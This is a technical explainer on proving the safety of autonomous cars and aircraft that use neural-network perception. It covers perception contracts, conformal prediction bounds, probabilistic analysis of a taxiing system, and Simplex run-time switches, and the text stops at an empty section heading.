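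A proof needs the largest difference between the two commands, not the average. If they never differ by more than D, in any state or weather, the actual car behaves like the surrogate car with a disturbance of at most D on its brakes, and reachability analysis can include that disturbance. But D is itself a limit on a learned system's error over all possible images, and direct verification was supposed to make such a limit unnecessary. Some researchers therefore leave out the image and fit an abstraction directly to recorded perception errors, while others accept a probability of safe taxiing instead of a proof.

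Tests can put an upper limit on how often the difference exceeds D. If engineers draw 300 images at random and the difference stays within D for all of them, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds D for fewer than 1% of images from the same conditions. At ten images a second, 1% could still mean an average of one violation every ten seconds. The result also applies only to the conditions they sampled. In the racing-car study, tests in the corridor with covered surfaces would have supported the lidar model, but it failed once the covers came off.

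## Can a contract on perception errors stand in for a sensor specification?

A neural network doesn't come with the error limits that makers of conventional sensors can give. Engineers can instead use a perception contract, which requires no model of the camera. They first work out which perception outputs the controller can tolerate in each state, then test whether the network's outputs stay within those limits.

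The term "perception contract" comes from software engineering, where a contract is a commitment that a program's output will stay within a specified range for a given input, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A perception contract differs slightly in that it relates the true state to the network's estimate of it, because nobody can define which images belong to which state. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that network verifiers therefore can't check it. Engineers can test it wherever they know the true state, for instance in a simulator or on a track with precise positioning.

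### Two conditions and a short proof

For each true state x, the contract gives a set M(x) of outputs that perception may produce. Let I be an invariant set of safe states. The functions f, g and h are those of the loop equation, and e again stands for the environment. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x in I and every environment e in E′.
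- Correctness: f(x, g(z)) is in I for every state x in I and every output z in M(x).

The proof that the closed loop is safe takes two lines:

1. If x(t) is in I, then the actual output z = h(x(t), e) is in M(x(t)), by conformance.
2. The next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(z)), is then in I, by correctness.

A car that starts in I therefore never leaves it. This holds even if the environment changes from one step to the next, such as when the car drives from sunshine into a tunnel, as long as the environment stays within E′.

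Either condition is easy to meet alone. Perception always conforms if M(x) contains every possible output, but the controller can't keep the car safe for all of them. If M(x) contains only the true value, correctness follows from the proof that assumes perfect perception, but no real network conforms.

The simplest contract sets a single error limit for all states, like the 0.46 metres in the first lane-keeping proof. According to Mitra and colleagues, such limits become too restrictive as the environment varies more. A contract can instead let the limit depend on the state. When the lane-keeping car is at rest 0.69 metres to the right of the centre, on the edge of its stability envelope, the Lyapunov function doesn't rise as long as the detector reports an offset to the right. The reported offset can therefore be up to 0.69 metres too small or several metres too large. The tight single limit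 comes from states such as 0.54 metres off centre and drifting outwards at 0.38 m/s, where the reported offset can be at most 0.48 metres too small.

In principle, a contract can also cover missed detections. In the car-following example, suppose perception misses the lead car and the ego vehicle holds its speed of 20 m/s for a 0.1-second step. The safety margin, which is the gap left after both cars brake fully, then shrinks by at most 2 metres. The contract can therefore allow a miss whenever the margin is above 2 metres. Below that, perception must report the lead car accurately enough for the controller to brake fully. Testers can check this requirement, unlike the general demand that the sensors detect everyone who matters. The studies below deal only with estimates of position and angle.

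### A contract for a lane detector

Hsieh and colleagues proposed a way to construct such sets in 2021, for the lane detector LaneNet. The full method appeared in 2022, when Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, applied it to a simulated Polaris GEM electric vehicle. The car drives at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) along a straight lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet and some geometry supply two numbers, the distance d from the lane centre and the angle ψ between the car and the lane. The Stanley controller, a standard steering rule, turns them into a steering angle:

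steering angle = ψ + arctan(0.45·d / 2.8),

with a limit of 35 degrees. A car that is 1 metre off centre and parallel to the lane steers back at 9 degrees.

The researchers chose to preserve the property that the tracking error √(d² + ψ²) never grows from one step to the next. They considered positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane direction, divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells, and generated at least 300 labelled images for each cell.

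In each cell, a linear regression predicts LaneNet's typical output from the true values z*. The contract's set is centred on this prediction, A·z* + b, so its centre includes any bias in LaneNet's typical output.

The size of the set comes from the safety requirement instead of the data. An optimisation program looks for the harmful output closest to the centre:

r = min ‖z − (A·z* + b)‖, over all states x in the cell and all outputs z for which f(x, g(z)) breaks the requirement.

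The contract allows every output within a radius slightly smaller than r. None of these outputs can make the tracking error grow, so correctness holds by construction. The radius is smaller if LaneNet is biased towards the harmful outputs. The calculation took an average of 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

Finally, the researchers checked the controller's C code with CBMC, a program verifier. They replaced perception with a function that may return any output the contract allows, and CBMC confirmed that the code preserves the requirement for every such output. Code can differ from the formula it implements, so it needs its own check. The formula above divides by the speed, for example, while the code uses a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

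A set with the same radius in every direction is simple, but it excludes many errors the car could tolerate. Suppose the car is 1 metre off centre and parallel to the lane, and LaneNet has no bias there. The car still steers the correct way if the reported angle is right and the distance is almost 1 metre too small, or if the distance is right and the angle is wrong by up to 9 degrees (0.16 radians). Because the same radius applies to both metres and radians, it can be no larger than 0.16, so the contract allows only 16 centimetres of error in the distance. The method also works with other shapes, which could allow some of the excluded errors.

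### How often LaneNet kept to it

The researchers then measured what share of LaneNet's outputs fell inside the contract on test images of two-, four- and six-lane roads, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, the share was above 90% in several cells. Smaller cells did better because the regression fits them more closely and because a single difficult state no longer sets the radius for a large area. The share rose when the researchers tested only on two-lane roads, where LaneNet's outputs vary less.

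The share was close to zero around the lane centre. When the tracking error is almost zero, nearly any wrong estimate makes it grow, so the contract allows almost no perception error. These failures are harmless because a car in the middle of its lane is in no danger. When the researchers required only that the tracking error stay below 1.27, the failures disappeared near the centre but remained in the corners of the map, where the car is far to one side and badly aligned with the lane.

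The choice of requirement also changed where failures occurred in the 2021 version. When the tracking error used only distance, the share was low all along the centre line. When the error combined distance and heading as the steering rule does, the share was low wherever the two cancel out. A low share can therefore result from the chosen proof and be weak evidence about the network.

With 300 images per cell, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90% confidence. That confidence applies to each cell separately, so among 160 cells, up to 16 bounds could be wrong on average. For 90% confidence in all 160 bounds at once, the margin must grow to about 11 points.

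Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe. Their images are spread evenly over the states and conditions, but a real car spends most of its time near the lane centre and encounters some lighting conditions far more often than others.

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, replaced the fixed shape with a decision tree. A learning program proposes a tree that accepts every pair of true and estimated values in the data. A verifier then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds this counterexample and tries again. One contract consists of four linear inequalities that a person can read, though the researchers believe a person would have struggled to write them. The contracts also fitted outputs recorded in later runs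 of the lane-keeping car and of a farm robot that drives between crop rows. The method must start from outputs that preserve the invariant, so it can't produce a contract for a region where the data already contain a dangerous error.

### Shrinking the environment until the proof succeeds

Hsieh's method fixes the safe set and then measures how many outputs fit. Lyapunov perception contracts, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, start from the outputs and look for the environments in which the proof works. Conformance means the same as before. For correctness, a Lyapunov function V must fall for every output the contract allows:

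∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x) for every z in M(x),

where f is now the rate at which the state changes when the controller receives z, and W is positive. The inequality has to hold everywhere outside a small target set around the equilibrium. The system then approaches the target set whichever of the allowed outputs it receives.

The algorithm needs a Lyapunov function to start with, and the one that proves the controller stable with perfect perception is a natural first guess. It then works as follows:

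1. Choose a wide range of environments, and one nominal environment in which the system is stable.
2. Draw random states and environments from this range and run perception on each. Fit the centre of the contract by regression. Then fit a radius for each state so that a chosen share of the outputs, such as 91%, lies inside.
3. Divide the states into small cells and compute an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each, using the kind of linear bounds that network verifiers use. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target set, stop.
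4. Otherwise remove some environments, keep the nominal one, and return to step 2.

Removing difficult environments reduces the spread of the outputs, which shrinks the radius and leaves fewer outputs for which V could rise. The algorithm returns a contract and a set of environments, which is a candidate for the operational design domain. Li and colleagues show that the search succeeds if the system is stable in the nominal environment. However, the remaining set may be too small for the lane keeper to be useful, for example if it includes only dry roads at noon.

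### Landing an aircraft by camera

The test case was a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. It starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees and 10 m/s. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position. Gyroscopes measure its orientation. The state has six variables, and the aircraft must end up within 3.6 metres of its reference path.

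One set of images came from a simulator with adjustable daylight and sun angle. The other came from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying brightness and snow. For both, the algorithm found a contract and an irregularly shaped set of environments in which the aircraft is stable if perception conforms to the contract.

An earlier version of the landing analysis, which used reachability analysis instead of a Lyapunov function, shows where such shapes come from. After 12 rounds of shrinking, the algorithm had removed much of the range with daylight below 0.6 or above 1.15, on a scale where 1 is normal. It had also removed a region of nearly normal daylight where glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angle but in dimmer daylight, between 0.4 and 0.6, perception worked because the sun made up for the missing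 light. An engineer who varied daylight and sun angle one at a time could have missed both effects.

The group then simulated 30 landings in the remaining environments, and all met the safety requirement. Of 10 landings in the environments the algorithm had removed, 8 violated it. So the algorithm separated good conditions from bad ones, though 30 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

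The procedure can also be applied to cars. It needs a controller, a model of the motion, a Lyapunov function and images with known positions, all of which exist for lane keeping. But a runway is much easier to perceive than a road, because it is a single object of known shape, always in view, and no other traffic crosses it. The aircraft also follows one straight path, while a car needs a new proof for each bend. Two numbers described the environment in each data set. On a road, worn paint, puddles, shadows and spray from a lorry would each need at least one more number, and the samples would have to cover their combinations.

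### How many images would it take?

The two-line proof requires conformance in every state and every environment, but data can establish it only for a share of the samples. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts* states as a theorem that the algorithm's output is a valid contract. However, the paper's definition requires every perception output to conform, and step 2 of the algorithm deliberately leaves some outputs outside the contract. The stability proof therefore applies only if every output is assumed to conform.

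Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the measured share and the true one. For n independent samples, the measured share is more than ε too high with a probability of at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this probability to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.001, a margin of ε = 0.01 takes about 34,500 samples. A margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many, so ε = 0.001 takes about 3.5 million. As in the surrogate tests, far fewer samples are enough if none of them falls outside the contract (about 6,900 to show that it covers 99.9% of outputs), but that can't be expected of a contract that leaves out 9% of the outputs from the start.

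Even when a high share of outputs conform to the contract, many violations can remain. The target in the earlier landing analysis was 90%, and 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed in the 30 simulated landings, which still leaves about 14 violations per landing. All 30 aircraft landed safely, but one left the reachable set that was supposed to contain every possible flight. Widening the contract would cover more outputs, but eventually V would no longer fall for every output the contract allows.

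The calculation also depends on how engineers draw the samples. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that they fix the contract first and then test it on new data. The algorithm of Li and colleagues fits the contract and measures conformance on the same samples, which tends to make the share look too high. Hsieh's separate test images avoid this problem. The result also holds only for the mixture of states and environments in the sample. Even if 99% of those outputs conform, low sun can keep a car outside its contract for minutes at a time. (Conformal prediction calculates its bounds differently but also starts from a sample.)

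### What testers can do with a contract

The researchers accept most of this. Astorga and colleagues write that nobody can formally prove conformance, but they defend contracts as a way to make testing more demanding.

A test drive usually counts as a success if the car stays in its lane, but an estimation error that does no harm on a dry road at low speed may be dangerous on a wet road or at a higher speed. If the invariant covers those conditions, comparing each estimate with the contract reveals the error without having to drive in them. The comparison requires the true position, so the test track needs accurate positioning equipment. Programs that search for misleading images can also use the contract, counting any image whose estimate falls outside it as a failure.

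Hsieh and colleagues similarly use their maps to find the states and environments in which perception is most fragile. Developers can collect more images there, change the controller so that it tolerates larger errors, or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

A contract therefore only partly replaces a sensor specification. It states how accurate perception must be in each state, which is more than developers of perception networks usually have. But a sensor specification also comes with evidence that the device meets it. For a network, the only such evidence is the test data, so confidence in the proof can be no higher than confidence in those data.

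Using a contract on the road raises further problems. The allowed outputs depend on the true state, which the car doesn't know, so it would have to invert the contract before it could check an estimate and raise an alarm. It also has to recognise when it is leaving the environments for which the contract holds. The landing study defines these environments by simulator settings, and a daylight value of 0.6 doesn't correspond to a particular light meter reading. Someone would have to relate such settings to real measurements, and establish the error in that relation, before a car could use the limits to decide when to hand over or stop.

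## How much do statistical error bounds guarantee?

A perception contract starts from the errors a controller can tolerate, and testing then measures how often the network stays within them. Conformal prediction instead starts from a sample of measured errors and calculates a bound that the next error will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It works for any kind of network and any distribution of errors. A control proof can use the bound as it would use an error limit from a sensor's data sheet, but the resulting safety guarantee also holds only with some probability.

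### Ranking the errors

Suppose engineers record n drives in which they know the car's true position, and note the largest perception error in each drive. They sort these n numbers and choose α, the probability of failure they will accept. The bound is the kth smallest number, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, the method gives no finite bound.

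If the lane detector's largest errors on nine drives are 8, 11, 12, 14, 15, 19, 22, 27 and 41 centimetres, then for α = 0.2, k is 8 and the bound is the eighth smallest error, 27 centimetres. If a tenth drive is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It therefore has an 80% probability of being among the lowest eight, and so at most 27 centimetres. By the Lyapunov proof with the best quadratic function, a car that starts in the lane centre then stays within about 29 centimetres of it with the same probability.

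For a probability of 90%, the bound rises to 41 centimetres. For 95%, k is 10, so nine drives are not enough. In general, a failure probability of α requires at least 1/α − 1 drives. That means at least 19 drives for a failure probability of 5%, and at least 9,999 for 1 in 10,000.

The probability is also an average over all the samples engineers might have collected, and theirs may contain unusually few difficult drives. With 9,999 independent drives, the bound's true failure rate has a 37% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. Engineers need about 30,000 drives to be 95% sure that it isn't.

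### From one image to a whole drive

Ranking single images would require far fewer drives, because one drive contains thousands of images. But a safety proof needs the bound to hold in every image of the drive. At ten images per second, an hour contains 36,000. If a bound holds for 99.99% of images and the errors are independent, the probability that it holds for the whole hour is 0.9999^36,000, or about 3%.

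Since real errors tend to last, the violations might all occur in one drive out of 10,000, or every drive might contain a few. The true probability of a drive without violations could therefore be anything from zero to 99.99%.

Separate bounds for each time step can still be combined into a bound for the whole drive, because the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of their individual chances of failing. This rule, the union bound, holds however the errors are related. But it divides the allowed failure probability among all the time steps. For a bound that holds with 95% probability over an hour, each time step is allowed a failure probability of 1 in 720,000, which requires data from at least 719,999 hour-long drives. Each bound would then be close to the largest error recorded at that moment.

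Using the largest error in each drive, as in the lane example, avoids the division, but one large error then sets the bound for the whole drive. If the detector is wrong by 41 centimetres only in sharp bends, the proof has to assume 41 centimetres on straight roads too.

### A separate bound for each region

Geng and colleagues, who pointed out that perception error depends on the car's state, divide up the states instead of the time. Their method has four steps:

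1. Cut the state space into boxes, for example the road before, in and after a bend.
2. Give each box a share of the allowed failure probability. For every calibration drive, record the largest perception error inside each box, and use the ranking formula to calculate a bound for that box.
3. Run reachability analysis, using each box's error bound for the states inside it.
4. Merge similar branches of the calculation when there are too many.

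The union bound now has one term per box. With seven boxes and a total error probability of 5%, each box needs at least 139 drives. If the bound instead had one term for each of 90 time steps, each step would need at least 1,799 drives.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boxes and their shares. It generates many random divisions, keeps the better half, and combines and alters those to produce new ones. It favours tight bounds in boxes that the car visits often, especially early in the drive, because uncertainty introduced early keeps growing.

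The fourth step is necessary because a reachable set that overlaps two boxes splits into two branches with different error bounds. After many steps there can be thousands of branches. The software groups those whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that encloses it. The enclosing set is an over-approximation, so the proof remains valid.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with 4,000 drives and a target of 95%. They compared it with a 2024 method by Matthew Cleaveland and three co-authors, which gives each time step its own bound and optimises how the bounds vary over time.

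The first system was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top. A network estimates the car's position from blurred greyscale images. With seven boxes, the widths of the reachable sets over 90 time steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-based result. On 2,000 new drives, the errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of cases with seven boxes and 94.2% with the time-based method. The seven-box calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based one. With only two boxes, the sets were far larger than the time-based ones.

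The second system was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner in five seconds. It resembles the car in the earlier lidar study, but the verifier didn't need a formula for what the lidar measures. The best solution with nine boxes was only slightly better than the time-based method. It proved that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20, and the reachable sets were almost the same size. Merging branches had a larger effect. With at most 25 branches per step, the calculation took 49 hours but proved a distance of only 9 centimetres. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and proved 21 centimetres. Allowing 500 tripled the time without increasing the distance.

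These proofs are useful for systems whose cameras or lidar nobody can model exactly. But a 95% guarantee for one corner allows a failure in one corner out of 20. If failures are independent, the guarantee for ten such corners in a row is only about 60%.

### Calculating the probability of an accident

Engineers can also estimate how often each perception error occurs and calculate how likely the errors are to cause an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line.

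They divided the distances into five zones and the headings into three, then counted the network's outputs on 11,108 images in a table called a confusion matrix. The aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead in 7,035 of the images. The network classified 67.5% of these correctly, 30.4% as turned to one side and 2.1% as turned to the other.

The matrix replaces the camera and the network in the analysis. At each step, the model draws an output at random according to the measured probabilities, applies the steering rule, and moves the aircraft to its next zone. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned by more than 35 degrees. This takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, however large the network is.

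The measured probabilities are uncertain, and accounting for that is much harder than treating them as exact. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the result, they could not get beyond four steps within two hours. Their model also draws each perception result independently of the last, so it leaves out errors that persist because the light or the road surface stays the same.

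Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters. They separated the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 time steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead:

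| Light | Probability of leaving the safe range |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model in effect resamples the lighting at every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark day.

Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for longer journeys. Suppose each stretch has an error probability of at most ε, and an aircraft that completes it safely is again in a condition for which ε holds. Then the error probability over k stretches is at most

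1 − (1 − ε)^k.

In bright light they proved this for ε = 1%. Even this small risk per stretch accumulates quickly, and the bound on the total risk reaches 63% after 100 stretches of 20 steps. When bright and dark stretches can follow one another in any order, ε is 30.6% and the bound reaches 84% after five stretches. These are upper limits, and the researchers advise treating the high probabilities with caution because the models are coarse.

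In their emergency-braking study, Cleaveland and colleagues account for uncertainty in the measured detection rates by replacing the rate for each distance band with a confidence interval. To be 95% confident in 42 bands at once, for example, they need about 99.9% confidence in each. They then widen each interval by the amount a fitted curve changes within the band, since the detector may do better at one end than at the other. Narrower bands need less of this widening, but they contain fewer images, which makes their confidence intervals wider. PRISM then searches for the worst combination of rates within the widened intervals.

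This guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each band as the true detection rate does. The confidence intervals also assume independent detections, but each 5-metre band contains eight or nine consecutive images from every approach to the same parked car. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### Compared with the risk on the road

With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip, a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could have ten trips a day outside its error bounds. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers have about one death per 9.2 million trips of 10 miles.

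To reach that probability with conformal prediction, engineers would need at least 9.2 million calibration trips, or 92 million miles. To be 95% sure of it, they would need 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated the same distance for road testing without any proof, because both results come from working out how many trips without a failure are needed to rule out a given failure rate. Calibration miles are also more expensive than test miles, since engineers have to know the true state throughout.

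The comparison is too strict in one respect, because an error outside the bounds rarely kills anyone. If only one violation in 1,000 led to a death, about 9,200 calibration trips would be enough to match the human rate on average. But the safety proof doesn't establish that factor of 1,000, because it doesn't cover what happens after an error exceeds its bound. Engineers would have to estimate the factor from crashes or simulations.

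### When the next drive is different

Even 275 million miles are useful only if the next trip resembles them. Conformal prediction requires the drives to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the order of all the drives, including the new one, would not change the probabilities. Independent drives under the same mixture of conditions are exchangeable. If engineers calibrate on a thousand dry days and it snows the next day, the new drive's error is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors, and it may well be the largest. A new city can have the same effect because its lane markings, vehicles and street lighting are different.

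A new controller also breaks the condition, even on the same road in the same weather, because it takes the car to different positions, which changes what the camera records. Engineers may cause this when they use an error bound to redesign the controller. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing the safety margins can invalidate the guarantee they were derived from. Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting all their driving data with the controller they verify.

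In their Mountain Car test, they trained the network on sharp images but calibrated and tested on blurred ones. The error bounds held despite this change because conformal prediction requires the calibration drives to resemble later ones, but doesn't require the network to be accurate.

*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a fairly mild change in driving scenarios. Two vision-language models, which process images and text together, judged from a camera image whether a planned path would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The researchers calibrated the judgements to detect 90% of the dangerous paths, then tested them in CARLA on new scenarios of the same three types: hard braking, pedestrians on the road, and walls. With one threshold for all scenes, the two models detected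 only 77.5% and 80.5%, so they missed about twice as many dangerous paths as the calibration allowed. The data set's 40,455 images came from only 30 underlying scenarios, so it was less varied than its size suggests.

### Can the bounds be corrected?

One remedy is to let the bound vary with the scene. When Marques and colleagues gave more weight to calibration images that resembled the current one, detection rose to 89.6% and 88.4%. But the method also gave false alarms on 51.8% and 44.5% of the safe paths, so a car that braked at every alarm would hardly be usable. Other adaptive methods widen the bound after each violation and narrow it when the errors stay small. They control the share of violations over a long period, but they need the true value to recognise a violation and can react only after it happens.

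Another remedy is to enlarge the bound in advance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to do this when the new distribution of errors differs from the old one by no more than a known amount. In the simplest version, the probability of any event changes by at most ε, so a bound that held with 99% probability still holds with probability at least 99% − ε. To keep 95% when ε is 4%, engineers calibrate for 99%, which takes at least 99 drives instead of 19.

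The correction works for modest targets but not for very strict ones. Keeping the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 requires ε to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, and a change of season could easily make it larger. Engineers also have to know ε before driving in the new conditions. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a generative model to supply data for changed environments, then enlarges the bounds to allow for the difference between generated and real data, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about the generative model instead of one about the weather.

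Engineers can also test whether an existing model of perception errors still fits in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a model with confidence intervals for the perception errors, much like that of Cleaveland and colleagues, and calculate a minimum probability of safety. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the old intervals. The resulting guarantee has two probabilities, such as "with 75% confidence, the system is safe at least 90% of the time".

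Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. In four sets of runs from the original environment, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the confidence was zero, and the vehicle's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The check clearly detected these large changes, but the researchers left out smaller ones because they could not determine whether the old model still applied.

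The reported confidence is the median over all the cells into which the states are divided. Up to half of the cells can therefore have lower confidence, and those might be the ones where the car is closest to danger. Using the worst cell would be safer, but cells with little data would then make the result too low to be useful. The check also took 1,000 runs with known true positions in each new environment. A company could collect these before it starts service in another city, but not while a car is driving into fog.

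## What can a car do at run time when its perception may be wrong?

A car that is already in fog has to work with the perception it has. Its software can hand control to a simpler controller before a collision becomes unavoidable, or plan for the most dangerous situation that fits the sensor data. It can also compare the perception network's output with that of a simpler detector whose limits engineers know. All of these measures still need some part of perception to be right.

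### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets an unverified controller, such as a neural network, drive for as long as a simple, verified one could still take over safely. A switch checks that the car's state is in a region where the verified controller, or safety controller, is sure to work, and changes controllers before the car leaves that region. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene in time.

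In the car-following example, the safety controller brakes fully, and at 20 m/s the region contains every gap above 18.3 metres. A barrier-function filter has a similar purpose, but it adjusts individual commands instead of replacing the controller.

The safety controller interrupts more often when the proved region is smaller. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues therefore give a mobile robot several safety controllers and compute the region for the current situation as the robot drives (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). Their system kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a network trained to imitate recorded driving was in control.

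### A model car that checks its next second

Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the switch computes the set of states the car could reach if it kept to the unverified controller's latest command for one second. If this reachable set touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the safety controller takes over. The unverified controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 1.5 seconds, so that the two don't alternate rapidly.

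The group simulated three unverified controllers at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s among other cars, in 60 one-minute runs each without the switch and 60 with it:

| Unverified controller | Runs with a collision, without Simplex | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 | 0 |
| Neural network with a camera | 41 | 12 |
| Steers into the widest gap | 6 | 10 |

The switch clearly helped the path follower and the neural network, but the gap-seeking controller did worse with it. In ten of the slowest runs, this controller never crashed without Simplex and crashed every time with it. Musau and colleagues don't explain this, but they had not verified their safety controller, a cautious version of the same gap-seeking program. It drove at no more than 0.3 m/s while the other cars drove at 0.5 m/s, so the other cars may have hit it from behind.

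The check also assumes that other cars keep their speed and direction for the next second. If one swerves, the model car may end up in a state where every manoeuvre leads to a collision. A much longer time horizon eliminated the remaining crashes, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time.

### The switch depends on perception

In these experiments, the switch had access to the other cars' positions and speeds, but the researchers did study uncertainty about the car's own position. When the car estimated its position from sensor data instead of receiving it from the simulator, the typical reachable set became 3.5 times as large. The neural network still drove 77% of the time, compared with 80% when the position was exact. When the model of the car's motion was also uncertain by 45%, the network drove only 1.6% of the time with the estimated position, compared with 38% with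 the exact one.

Known uncertainty therefore makes the car slower, but an error that the switch doesn't allow for makes it unsafe. Suppose perception overestimates every gap by 10 metres. The switch in the car-following example then changes controllers when the true gap is 8.3 metres instead of 18.3. If the lead car brakes fully at that moment, the ego vehicle hits it at a relative speed of 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). If perception doesn't report the lead car, the switch leaves the unverified controller in charge.

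### Which states fit the observation?

On the road, a car has to use its perception contract in reverse, going from an output y to the set of all true states in which the contract allows y. This set is the inverse contract for y.

Suppose a contract allows the reported gap to be anything from 80% to 110% of the true gap. If perception reports 33 metres, the true gap is between 33/1.1 = 30 metres and 33/0.8 = 41.3 metres, so a conservative controller brakes as if the gap were 30 metres.

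In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a neural network to supply such sets for a small drone that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The network takes the drone's state and the pad's estimated position, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. The training penalises ellipsoids that exclude the true position or are large, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad but be useless for locating it.

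The drone had to turn off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. If the ellipsoid didn't fit in a box that size, the drone flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, while a version that acted on its first estimate failed in nine of ten.

The main source of error was a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. With the same delay as in training, the true position lay outside the ellipsoid in 0.19% of measurements, although each test had only about 300 measurements, too few to establish such a low rate. With the longest delay tested, it lay outside in 11.05%. An inverse contract, like any other statistical bound, can therefore become wrong when conditions change.

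Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error rate, but it contains the term

(12L/α)·√(p/N).

Here p is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of training samples, L measures how strongly the parameters affect the result, and α is a training setting. For this network, p is about 11,000 and N is 5,000, so the square root is about 1.5. Unless L/α is below 0.06, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

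Missed detections are especially hard to invert. Suppose, as in the earlier car-following contract, that perception may miss the lead car only while the safety margin is above 2 metres. If perception reports an empty road, then either the road is empty or there is a car ahead and the margin is above 2 metres. A controller that allows for both cases can hold its speed of 20 m/s for the next tenth of a second but cannot accelerate, so it could never speed up even when the road is empty.

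### Acting on the riskiest possibility

Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract to correct a cruise control that also keeps the car in its lane. In each time step, the software does the following:

1. Yolo, LaneNet and a depth camera supply the gap to the lead car, the distance from the lane centre and the angle to the lane.
2. A Bayesian neural network infers a set of states that could have produced these values.
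3. The software discards any state outside the invariant set R and picks the riskiest of the rest.
4. The controller receives the values that perfect perception would report in that state.

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight follows a probability distribution instead of being fixed as in an ordinary network, so the same input can give different answers. The software runs the network several times with newly drawn weights, and the answers form the set. Miao and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 pairs of observations and true states from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

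Their theorem states that a car that starts in R stays in R under three conditions:

- The inferred set always contains the true state.
- The controller keeps the car in R when perception is perfect.
- Any action that keeps the car in R from a riskier state also keeps it in R from a less risky one.

The proof relies on the true state being in the set, which means it can't be riskier than the state the software picked. The controller's action would keep the car in R from that state, so it also keeps the car in R from the true state.

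The last condition, which one could call monotone risk, suits braking, because braking hard enough for a gap of 30 metres is also hard enough for a gap of 41. It doesn't suit steering, because the car must steer right at the left edge of R and left at the right edge. Whichever edge counts as riskier, the action that is safe there is unsafe at the other. Miao and colleagues measure risk by how close the car is to the unsafe set in heading, lane position and gap, and they adjusted the weights by trial to meet the condition, but no choice of weights can resolve this conflict. The proof still works at any moment when all the possible states require the same steering.

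### Fifty-four drives in the simulator

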